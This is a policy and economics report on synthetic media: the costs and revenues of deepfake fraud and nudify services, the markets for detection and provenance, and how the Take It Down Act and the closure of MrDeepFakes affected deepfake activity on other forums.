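# The Economics of Synthetic Media: Who Profits from Fakes and from Verification

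## Who buys, who sells and who is harmed

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that people make or alter with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't. The word comes from the handle of a Reddit user who in 2017 put celebrities' faces onto actors in pornographic films (Kirkpatrick 2026, *Deepfakes at Face Value*). Making deepfakes then took technical skill, and their quality was uneven. Now anyone can upload a yearbook photo to an app and get a fake nude of the person in it within minutes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*).

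Both attackers and defenders make money from synthetic media. In this report, an attacker is anyone who gains by making or using synthetic media against someone, and a defender is anyone who tries to prevent, expose or undo this. Some attackers run nudifiers, which are websites, apps or bots that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. These images are synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and the trade already brings in millions of dollars. Fraudsters clone voices and faces to get people to send them money. Among defenders, some firms sell detection, which means judging from the media itself whether it is synthetic. Others sell provenance, a record of where a file came from and how it changed. An industry coalition called C2PA publishes an open standard for signed provenance records, known as Content Credentials, and certificate authorities issue the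 digital certificates used to sign them. Takedown and reputation firms charge people to remove pictures of them from the internet.

| Market | Who pays | Who earns | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudifiers | People who want a fake nude of someone | Site and app operators, and the businesses that serve them | The person in the picture, who is no party to the sale |
| Fraud by fake voice or face | The victim, unknowingly | Fraudsters | The victim, or a bank that has to refund the victim |
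| Detection | Banks, employers, media and technology firms | Detection vendors | Buyers of a poor detector, and honest people it wrongly flags |
| Provenance | Device makers, software firms, publishers | Certificate authorities and advisers | Honest people whose pictures carry no record |
| Paid removal | The person in the picture | Takedown and reputation firms | The same person, who pays to repair what someone else did |

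The table has no row for platforms because they are involved in every row. Ding and colleagues counted 11 kinds of technology behind synthetic NCII, including models and nudifier apps but also ordinary infrastructure such as search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and payment processors.

Most of the harm has fallen on private people. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) compared the incidents of 2022–2026 with 438 research papers on detection. Of the 389 papers that addressed a particular threat, 71% dealt with face-swaps and talking-head video of public figures, and one dealt with fake nudes that people make of their peers. Yet the incidents were mainly peer-made nudes, scam calls in cloned voices, and frauds that exploit the victim's emotions. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images spread through more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were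 minors. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a 2024 national election.

Financial losses are harder to measure. Raza puts fraud losses from synthetic media in the billions. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the FBI's first separate count of AI-related scams found $893 million in losses across 22,364 complaints in 2025, an average of about $40,000. The count includes fake profiles and identity documents as well as voices and video. The total was about 4% of the $20.9 billion in cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded that year. SecureWorld (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum, which seems right, since a victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

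### What a viewer has to believe

Deception harm happens only if somebody believes the fake, as when a clerk wires money because the caller sounds like the finance director. Depiction harm happens even when everyone knows the picture is fake. If a girl's classmates pass around a fake nude of her, certifying that it is fake does little to help her, because they already know that and one of them made it.

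Ding and colleagues note that the face-swaps of the 2010s looked much less realistic than today's output and still did extreme harm to the people in them. Kirkpatrick uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake from another person's public photos, and it is guaranteed that nobody else will ever see it or know of it. Nobody believes anything false and nobody's reputation suffers. Kirkpatrick argues that the maker still wrongs the person by taking over their authority to decide what others do with their likeness. He admits that this argument cannot persuade readers who see the deepfake as only a sexual fantasy. Depiction harm does not depend on the argument, because ordinarily the picture circulates and the victim knows about it.

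Verification, whether by detection or provenance, establishes whether something is real. This can prevent deception harm, since a clerk who learns in time that a request is fake does not send the money. It does not prevent depiction harm, which does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real. One image can cause both kinds of harm. If an employer mistakes a fake nude for a real one, proof that it is fake can repair the damage caused by that mistake. Platforms can also use detectors to find fake nudes, but it is deleting the images that helps the person depicted. StopNCII, a service that lets platforms block images by matching digital fingerprints, works without establishing whether a picture is real.

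Even when the harm is deception, verification works only in some channels. Raza gives the example of a parent on the phone who wonders whether the voice is really their daughter's, and a live call carries no signature to check.

### When an attack pays

An attack pays when

p·v > c + q·F

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, v is what the attacker gets if it does, c is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty, in money terms.

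The rule simplifies one from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In the notation used here, an offence with proceeds Y has expected utility q·U(Y − F) + (1 − q)·U(Y), where U is the value the offender places on an amount of money. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − q·F. Most fakes fail, so the rule replaces Y with p·v. It also moves the cost of trying to the other side of the comparison, and that cost includes whatever the attacker could have earned doing something else.

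Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam call succeeds 2% of the time and brings in $20,000 when it does. Each call then brings in $400 on average. If a call costs $50 to prepare and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $100,000, its expected cost is $50 + $100 = $150. The scammer gains an average of $250 per call.

AI affects both p and c. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes this argument for software attacks, whose total value is the profit per victim times the number of victims. Attackers used to target many victims with the same attack, because tailoring one to each victim took expensive human work. A scam call in a grandchild's voice is a tailored attack, and voice-cloning software removes much of the labour that used to make such calls unprofitable.

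The rule also shows why fake nudes are a different problem. A nudifier's customer does not need to fool anyone, so p is close to 1 however good detectors are. That leaves defenders with raising c, q or F, which they can do by closing sites, cutting off payments or prosecuting. Closing a site raises c only to the extent that the next site is more expensive or harder to find, because customers can move there, which economists call displacement.

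### When a defender buys protection

A defender buys protection when

attempts × fall in success rate × loss borne by the buyer > price.

If a bank's customers face 1,000 of those scam calls a year and each successful call causes a $20,000 loss, a detector that cuts the success rate from 2% to 1% prevents ten successful scams, worth $200,000. A bank that bears all the losses should be willing to pay up to that amount. If customers bear half the losses, the detector stops just as much fraud but is worth only $100,000 to the bank. The bank would then reject it at a price of $120,000, even though it would prevent $200,000 in combined losses to the bank and its customers.

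The half that falls on customers is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the people who decide and are paid. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare network insecurity to air pollution and traffic congestion, where each person's carelessness partly harms others. Nudifiers are the extreme case, because the buyer and the seller are both content and all the harm falls on a third person whom neither takes into account.

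A purchase can make sense for a bank and halve its losses without deterring attackers. At a 1% success rate, each call still earns the attacker $200 on average and costs $150, so the calls continue. They become unprofitable only when the success rate falls below 0.75%.

There is also a limit to what a sensible buyer spends. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes the best-known model, by Gordon and Loeb, in which the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Here the expected loss without the detector is $400,000, so the limit is about $147,000, or half that if customers bear half the loss. The 37% limit holds for two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces risk, but other researchers have constructed cases in which it fails.

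Who bears the loss is partly a legal choice. Anderson and Moore describe how American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks usually avoided refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. This gave British banks less reason to buy security, yet they spent more on it than American banks and still suffered more fraud, because staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously grew careless. So liability affects how well a firm uses its protection as well as how much it buys.

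In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money to an account the fraudster controls. Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to refund most victims, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost evenly (Payment Systems Regulator, *APP scams performance report*, 2026). Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, according to Frontier Economics (2026), which evaluated the scheme. Victims got back 89% of the value of their claims in the first quarter of 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the evaluation found lower fraud losses and a net benefit in the first year. Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) object that the scheme repays victims without stopping the scams.

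The figures cover all scams, with or without AI, so they are evidence about liability in general. In the worked example, the even split again leaves the sending bank with half of each loss, so the detector is still worth $100,000 to it. The other half moves from customers to the receiving banks. That is an improvement, because a receiving bank can close a fraudster's account and a customer can't, but no single bank has the full incentive to buy the detector.

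### Paying for quality nobody can see

The purchase rule assumes that the buyer knows how far the success rate will fall, but often only the seller has any idea. Akerlof (1970) analysed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as the example. Anderson and Moore give a simple version. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500. At that price nobody with a good car will sell, so only lemons remain and the price falls towards $1,000.

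The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where no cars sell even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price P up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than P to them, so the average car on offer has quality P/2. Buyers value that car at three quarters of P, so they won't pay P for it.

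Detection tools seem likely to have the same problem as used cars, arguably in a worse form. The owner of a lemon finds out when it breaks down, but a bank learns of a missed fake only if it later comes to light. *VendorBench-100* (2026) warns against trusting vendors' marketing without independent tests. Detectors also become outdated as fakes improve. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that once fakes match the distribution of real images exactly, no detector can beat always guessing the more common kind.

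Published quality scores help buyers somewhat. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people were given tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the bad ones, enough to offset a doubling in their number, but it helped less when most systems were bad. Even with full information, people handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

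Certificates are the other usual remedy, and they can backfire. Anderson and Moore cite Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of sites with a trust certificate from one large vendor. Dubious firms had the most to gain from looking respectable, so they were more likely to buy one.

### The balance between the two sides

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Suppose the fraudsters in the example spend another $50,000 to make 1,000 more calls, which doubles expected losses from $400,000 to $800,000. If the bank then buys the detector for $120,000, the fraudsters' success rate drops to 1% and expected losses return to $400,000. The bank has spent $2.40 for each extra dollar the fraudsters spent. Whether that ratio rises or falls as both sides spend more is a separate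 theoretical question.

A ratio above one does not mean that the defender loses, since a bank with $400,000 at stake will gladly pay $120,000 to protect it. The ratio also cannot be inferred from the price of a fake. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) correctly observe in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that generating a fake costs less than authenticating a recording thoroughly. But a clerk can defeat the fake without authenticating the recording, by hanging up and calling the finance director back on a known number, which costs no more than a phone call.

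### How big are these markets?

Nobody outside the trade seems to know how large the market for deepfake detection is. Deloitte, the consultancy, cites an analysts' estimate that it would grow from $5.5 billion in 2023 to $15.7 billion in 2026. *Deepfake AI Detection Market* (Sharmishtha M., 2025), a report sold by Kings Research, puts the 2023 figure at $563.4 million, about a tenth as much. MarketsandMarkets' *Deepfake AI Market* estimates $857.1 million in 2025 for detection and generation software together. All three forecasts put growth at 42% or 43% a year, even though the first two differ tenfold on the market's size in 2023.

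The forecasters have something to sell. Deloitte mentions in the same article that it has joined C2PA. Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection surging to $5B in revenue by 2027 for IDV protection* announces a forecast published with a buyer's guide. Gartner's *Deepfake Detection Market*, which forecasts that companies will spend more than $25 billion authenticating content in 2030, appears on a page promoting the firm's vendor ratings. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but readers are no better able to check them than banks are to check a detector.

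Counts of fakes deserve the same caution. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate from the security firm DeepStrike that online deepfakes rose from roughly 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%". But a sixteenfold rise over two years is an average annual growth rate of about 300%.

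## Nudify sites and apps: prices, revenue and affiliates

Customers can reach a nudifier through a website, a phone app or a Telegram bot. Researchers know most about the websites. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 of them in July 2024. They found the sites through lists from campaign groups and "top nudifying apps" articles on Google, and stopped once further articles turned up nothing new. They went through each site as a new customer would, from the landing page to account deletion. They uploaded no photos, because they thought it wrong to give the operators real people's pictures, and they bought nothing. Their findings therefore describe what the sites advertise, and a site may deliver less.

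Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Ten had terms of service that required the consent of the person in the picture, but no site checked for it.

### From the free picture to the paid plan

The sites are easy to try. Four of the 20 never asked for a login, even to generate images, and 12 accepted a Google account. Fourteen offered something free. Eight of those would undress the person in a photo for free, but all eight blurred the result or put a large watermark across it, so the customer had to pay for a usable picture. These samples, which the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market don't get, probably help sales.

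On eight sites, more expensive subscriptions unlocked more features, and some of these sites offered undressing only on a higher plan. Seven sites gave all subscribers much the same features, but more expensive plans included more images and a bigger discount on extra ones. Four sites had a single price, which averaged $16 a month. The remaining site charged per picture and employed people to edit each photo with AI tools.

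Much of what the more expensive plans added was typical of paid software. Ten sites sold a better place in the queue, eight sold faster generation, and seven sold watermark removal. Nine could also put the person in the photo into a sexual scene. Two charged customers to delete their history of generated images, but Gibson and colleagues found no site that would avoid storing the victim's original photo, even for a fee.

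What the sites sold had changed little by early 2026. The fullest survey of the trade, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), found 181 sites through search engines and links on social media, and analysts checked each one by hand. Typically a site gave away one to five images and then sold bundles of credits for $9.99 to $49.99, or subscriptions for $9.99 to $19.99 a month. Some sites sell their own invented currency, which makes it harder to see what a single picture costs. Matthew Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* (2026), a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, shows one service selling "gems" and another selling "desires".

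### What one picture costs

Gibson and colleagues found that the 19 automated sites charged an average of $0.31 an image on their cheapest paid plans, with a range from $0.06 to $1.00. The true minimum may be lower, since the researchers also list an entry plan of 900 images for $15, or less than two cents each. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a shorter article by some of the same researchers, gives an average of $0.64 for the 20 sites and does not explain the difference.

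The article compares its $0.64 with $87.50, the average price of a commissioned video on MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes that closed in May 2025. The $87.50 figure comes from *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected the site's public pages in late 2023, including 830 threads in which a buyer offered to pay for a custom deepfake. The average is based on only 58 posts that named a price, because buyers and sellers mostly haggled in private.

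Those prices ran from $1 to $1,500, and about a third were at least $100. Buyers would pay more for a video with several targets or difficult camera angles. They would also pay more for a male target, because sellers had fewer ready-made collections of men's faces. A video's length had little effect on its price. The $1,500 price was a moderator's suggestion for a film scene that the moderator thought AI could not produce and a special-effects artist would have to make by hand.

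The commissioned video cost about 137 times as much as the nudifier's picture, but this compares a custom video with a stock image. A closer comparison is between images. The one site in Gibson and colleagues' sample that employed people charged $20 for an undressed picture, about 65 times the automated average of $0.31, though this relies on a single seller. For video, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Telegram bots' prices start at around $1, the same as for images. This is a starting price rather than an average, and a bot's video is presumably worse than a commissioned one. Still, the large fall in price looks real.

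Sellers on MrDeepFakes scorned cheap work, and one moderator warned buyers that nobody could deliver quality for $10 to $50. Quality matters to a customer who wants a convincing film, but much less to the person in the picture, who suffers depiction harm either way. In the previous section's attack rule, automation cut the customer's cost *c* from tens of dollars and a search for a willing seller to small change and a few seconds' wait.

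Nudify sites also have to compete on price with free tools. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running thread on the anonymous forum 4chan, where people share models and instructions for making synthetic NCII on their own computers. In the thread, 30% of reactions to links to commercial nudifiers were negative, while about 90% of reactions to shared add-ons for free models were positive. But using the free tools takes some skill and suitable hardware, and only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image were publicly fulfilled. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that disappointed requesters may turn to commercial apps, though they did not track whether any did. The suggestion is plausible, and it implies that the sites are selling convenience.

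### Getting paid

Seventeen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined accepted cryptocurrency. Five accepted nothing else, and four offered a 10% to 20% discount for using it. Eight took PayPal and seven took cards. The operators offering discounts presumably find cards costly or expect to lose access to them.

Most customers find buying cryptocurrency a nuisance, though, and a small industry of intermediaries now lets them pay by card instead. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned its 181 sites for the names and logos of payment firms and found Square on 39, PayPal on 20 and Visa on 19. A logo does not prove that a site can take the payment, so the analysts went through the payment process by hand on 28 of the busier sites. On some, the "pay by card" button led to an intermediary that settled the payment in cryptocurrency. Customers fill in a familiar card form, but the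 card company may see only a purchase from a crypto firm, which makes the nudifier harder to identify and cut off.

Telegram Stars, the platform's in-app currency, work in a similar way. People buy them through Apple's App Store or Google Play. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, and many nudifier bots inside Telegram rely entirely on Stars or other in-app payments. A customer can therefore pay a nudifier without giving it a card number, and the app store processes only the purchase of Stars.

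One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and also uses people it calls "dealers", who take customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo, Cash App, Zelle and Revolut and pass it on. A public Google Form advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for the work. If those figures are accurate, dealers also earn money from the trade. A payment firm that wants to stop them has to find them among millions of people sending money to friends.

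### Affiliates and resellers

An affiliate earns a share of the revenue from each customer who arrives through their link. Eight of the 20 sites ran such programmes, and six published their rates: one paid 25%, two paid 30%, two paid 40% and one paid 50%. At 40%, an affiliate who brings in a customer on a $16 monthly plan earns $6.40. A site willing to give up half of a customer's payment probably spends very little on making the pictures.

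Five sites had a more modest scheme that gave any user two or three free credits for each new account they referred. This gets customers to advertise the site at almost no cost to it.

The operator of one affiliate programme claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, at commission rates of up to 40%, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Patane reports what appears to be the same claim but could not verify it. If it is true, affiliates have brought the service at least $6.5 million in sales since the programme began. But the operator uses the claim to recruit affiliates, so it has an incentive to inflate the figure.

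Patane traced some of the promoters' methods. In the second half of 2025, spammers planted PDFs on the websites of dozens of universities and government agencies, including Harvard Business School, because search engines rank such sites highly. Buttons in the PDFs led to nudifiers and other sexual AI services. Somebody also used an AI platform's public chat pages to mass-produce articles meant to rank on Google. On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, posted more than 74,000 messages for one nudifier between April 2025 and February 2026, all variations on 16 templates. Patane closely examined ten of the busiest accounts and found that their posts got little or no response, but this kind of spam costs so little that it can be profitable even if hardly anyone clicks.

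Medeiros and colleagues collected 78,308 posts and comments made from June to November 2025 in six Reddit forums devoted to sexual AI content, and found 3,683 that mentioned a commercial nudifier. Two thirds of these contained a referral link. Only one mentioned consent. Most promoters were amateurs, and the average one posted a referral link only 2.4 times. Many added their links to threads that were already popular, and one post about a Telegram bot received more than 380 replies with referrals. Some users traded clicks with one another to earn referral credits. The speed of some replies suggests that bots also took part.

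One nudifier, which the researchers call Application A, dominated these mentions until October 2025. That month its operator added a clause to the terms of service that let it end any rewards programme and remove credits from users' accounts at its discretion. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that action by a provider can reduce promotion. Their evidence is limited to the timing of the fall on six subreddits, which could be a coincidence, and their data end a few weeks after the change. Some users also moved to other apps, so promotion of nudifiers overall may have fallen less. Even so, people who promote an app for credits would probably stop once they could lose them. Anyone other than the operator who wanted the same result would have to stop the rewards from outside, for instance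 by getting payment firms to block the commissions. That is harder when programmes pay affiliates in cryptocurrency, as three of the eight that Gibson and colleagues found said they did.

Five of the 20 sites also sold access to other sellers through a programming interface, which lets another website send photos to the nudifier's model and get the results back. Access cost $20 to $299 a month and averaged $92. The $299 plan explicitly allowed resale and came with an account manager and a marketing plan. A newcomer can therefore open a nudifier without training a model or knowing how one works.

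If a regulator closes a reseller's shop, the supplier's model keeps running and the reseller can open again under a new name. Gibson and colleagues suggest going after suppliers instead, because closing one leaves every shop that depends on it without a product until it finds another supplier. Nobody seems to have counted how many shops each supplier serves, so the size of the benefit from targeting suppliers is unknown.

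### Fewer owners than sites

The count of 181 sites overstates the number of businesses. Four in five sites hid their owners' names in the public domain name register, so the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for other links between them. Identical site icons pointed to at least 12 groups of sites under common control, and matching support email addresses and terms of service connected others. Nine sites shared both an icon and an internet address. Ten others shared only an internet address at one hosting firm, which is weaker evidence because a host's unrelated customers can share one.

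An operator with several sites can aim each one at a different group of customers. One operator ran a main site, a second site with a similar name and three accounts on X, each for an audience of a different gender or sexual orientation. When one site closes, the operator can also send its customers to another at little cost.

The owners also spread their companies across borders. One of the busiest nudifiers is registered in England, partly at a residential address in Norwich, and in Belize, while its terms of service are governed by Estonian law. One company takes the customers' money and another provides the service. The institute identified 14 companies, in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and found none based in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership.

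Their suppliers are much more concentrated. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, served 104 of the 181 sites, and the hosting firm Vercel served 28. The institute stresses that nothing suggests these firms know what their customers sell. It argues that a few of them acting together could disrupt much of the trade, but expects operators to quickly switch suppliers if only one firm acts.

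### How much the trade earns

Traffic is easier to estimate than income. The 181 sites together had an estimated 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest had about 9 million. These figures were modelled by SimilarWeb, a web-analytics firm, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The total probably counts people more than once if they visited several sites. It also includes visitors with innocent purposes, because the sample includes face-swap tools and general image editors that lack safeguards, as well as sites that call themselves undressing tools.

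About half of the visits to the ten largest sites came from people who went straight to the address, a quarter from unpaid search results and 16% from links on other websites. These shares don't measure how many paying customers the affiliates bring in, because not every visitor pays and customers who come back to use their credits would mostly go straight to the address.

The most quoted estimate of nudifier sites' income, $36 million a year, comes from Lakatos, who reviewed 85 of the sites for the publication Indicator in July 2025. Combining his observations with data from outside analytics services, he estimated that 18 of the sites had earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. Doubling both figures gives $5.2 million to $36.8 million a year, so $36 million is near the top of a sevenfold range. Ding and colleagues repeated it as "over $36 million", which wrongly presents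 the upper estimate as a minimum.

The range may also be too low for the whole trade, because it leaves out the other 67 sites in the sample, any sites that Lakatos did not find, and sales made on Telegram. It describes the market in mid-2025, and Indicator (2025) later reported that ten of the top nudifier sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Traffic to one of the best-known sites had more than doubled from its average in the first half of the year, which suggests that customers often switch sites while total traffic stays fairly steady.

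At 31 cents an image, even $5.2 million, the bottom of the range, would buy nearly 17 million images. This is only an indication of scale, because customers surely leave some credits unused and many will make several images of the same person. Even so, a trade that is tiny by the standards of the technology industry can harm a great many people.

The usual revenue figure for nudify phone apps is $122 million, an estimate by the analytics firm AppMagic that appears in the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (April 2026). It is the lifetime revenue of the nudify apps that the American watchdog group found in the two companies' app stores, which had 483 million downloads. The group's researchers searched both stores for seven terms, such as "nudify", "deepfake" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each with photos of AI-generated women.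 About 40% of these apps could show the women nude or scantily clad. The totals also include nudify apps that the researchers found through the stores' suggested search terms.

The $122 million is a lifetime total, so it cannot be compared with an annual figure for websites. It also includes everything customers paid for in those apps, many of which have other uses. Some are face-swap apps or photo editors that can also undress people. A lawyer for one of them, Reface, said that Google had investigated the app and found that it complied with all store policies. A developer in Tokyo who had built a chat app on xAI's Grok model said he had no idea that it could produce nudified images. Part of the $122 million therefore came from people who never used the apps to undress anyone, but no public data show how much. The total works out at about 25 cents a download, less than the average price of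 a single image on the websites' cheapest plans, so most people who installed these apps probably paid nothing.

An earlier Tech Transparency Project investigation, published in January 2026, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The two reports' samples must contain different apps, because lifetime downloads cannot fall from 705 million to 483 million. The $5 million rise in revenue over the three months between the reports is therefore not evidence of a trend. The totals also cannot be added together, because apps such as DreamFace and Reface appear in both reports.

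None of these revenue figures covers the Telegram bots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified at least 36 in a survey of public Telegram channels, but it had no access to private groups. Bots that take payment in Telegram Stars need neither a website nor an app store listing, the two places where researchers have looked for revenue.

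## The closure of MrDeepFakes and the Take It Down Act: what enforcement did to the market

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, the first federal law against publishing intimate images, real or synthetic, without the consent of the person in them. The Senate had already passed it, and President Trump had indicated he would sign it. A week later MrDeepFakes, the site where buyers had offered an average of $87.50 for a custom video, shut down. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the notice on its homepage: "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently." The operators wrote that they had also lost data and would not relaunch. They did not name the provider, and nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted it to withdraw.

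Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing such images took effect at once, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply with their duties (IAPP, *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, 2026). They must now give people a way to request removal, and take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. It wrote to 15 large platforms, including Meta, X and Reddit, before the deadline and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026).

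The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudifiers. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, about what 3,300 customers pay for a month at $16, the average for single-price nudify sites. But the FTC alleged only that the companies gave victims no way to request removal. A nudifier could presumably add a form to its site and keep selling. Few victims could use the form anyway. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) that it is almost impossible to determine which website generated an image.

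It is also unclear whether the Act covers every nudifier. It applies to services that mainly host their users' content and to those that regularly publish, host or "make available" non-consensual intimate images. A site that makes a picture and gives it to a single customer is covered only if that counts as making it available. The FTC wrote that it had "reason to believe" the companies were covered, but that its letters were not a formal finding. Four months later, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints.

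In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* that it and Homeland Security had seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, the first domain seizures under the Act. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Deepfake site taken down by DOJ DHS* (2026), Italian police had tipped off U.S. authorities, and U.S. authorities passed evidence to France, where police arrested an IT professional in Nice who allegedly ran CFAKE.

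Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, four million views a month, and roughly $64,000 in cryptocurrency from advertising. That is less than $5 for each person depicted. Malwarebytes puts the maximum fine for the more serious charge at about $580,000, nine times the advertising income. If the $64,000 was all the site earned, a one-in-nine chance of that fine would have made it a losing business, even ignoring the possible seven years in prison. Before the arrest, the operator probably thought the risk was much lower than that.

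Other cases have targeted individuals who publish images. In April 2026 James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty to crimes that included publishing digital forgeries. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by the American campaign group NCOSE, reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. Closing any one of them would hardly have slowed him. In May the Justice Department arrested two more men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, over thousands of deepfakes.

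### Three forums over 48 weeks

The best evidence on how the law and the closure affected the wider trade comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. Website A, which they left unnamed to avoid advertising it, is a forum for sexual media with a section for deepfakes of well-known people. Website B is an image board where users tag their uploads. The third site is 4chan, where they read the text of 1,000 opening posts on the Adult Requests board and classed 86% as requests for synthetic NCII, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

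To judge the effect of the events, the researchers estimated how many posts there would have been otherwise, using a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they looked for a weighted average of other sections on the same site, mostly ordinary pornography, that had matched its weekly posts before 28 April. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake section had 1,000 posts a week and two ordinary sections had 800 and 1,300. Adding 60% of the first and 40% of the second also gives 1,000. If the ordinary sections later grow to 900 and 1,400, the same weights predict 1,100 posts for the deepfake section. If it actually has 1,800, the estimated effect is 700 posts a week.

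That gap could have arisen by chance, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. They ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its prediction after 28 April, relative to how far it had departed before.

| Section | Average gap in weekly posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
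| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Website A also gained about 111 extra contributors a week who had not posted in the previous two months, and Website B's AI section gained 11. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity around without reducing it. They found no evidence that any of the three sites was taking material down.

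### Did the closure cause the rise?

The rise on Website A started too early for the closure to have caused it. Posts began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes shut. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the American law, or that the rise was related to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by 16 March. They reran the analysis with 16 March as the starting date and got almost the same average gap, 763 posts a week. The contrast between how well the prediction fit before and after the starting date became about eight times sharper. They treat this as a sign that the result is robust, but it also suggests that the change began in March, while MrDeepFakes was still open.

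Better or cheaper AI tools could have produced the same pattern. The comparison sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so they would not grow when image generators improve, and the method would count the whole difference as an effect of the law and the closure. Website B's results fit this explanation, because its "AI-generated" section rose clearly while its "Fakes" section did not. The AI tag also covers pictures of people who don't exist, so growth there need not mean more victims.

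The 4chan result has a different problem, because the site was offline from 14 to 25 April and was still recovering when the House voted. The other boards went down too, which helps the comparison, but they may have recovered at different speeds. Also, with only ten boards to rank, any given board would come first by chance one time in ten, which falls short of the usual one-in-twenty standard.

The method also cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, and the two may have changed posting in opposite directions. The closure would send users to other forums, while fear of prosecution would keep some from posting at all. Posts could therefore rise even if the law deterred some users.

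Migration from MrDeepFakes is also too small to explain the increase. The site had 48,734 posts by late 2023, an average of under 200 a week since it opened in 2018. Website A alone gained 737 a week. The posts may not be comparable, because one site's typical post may be a video and the other's a photo, and MrDeepFakes may have grown in its last 18 months. Even so, most of the new activity probably came from elsewhere.

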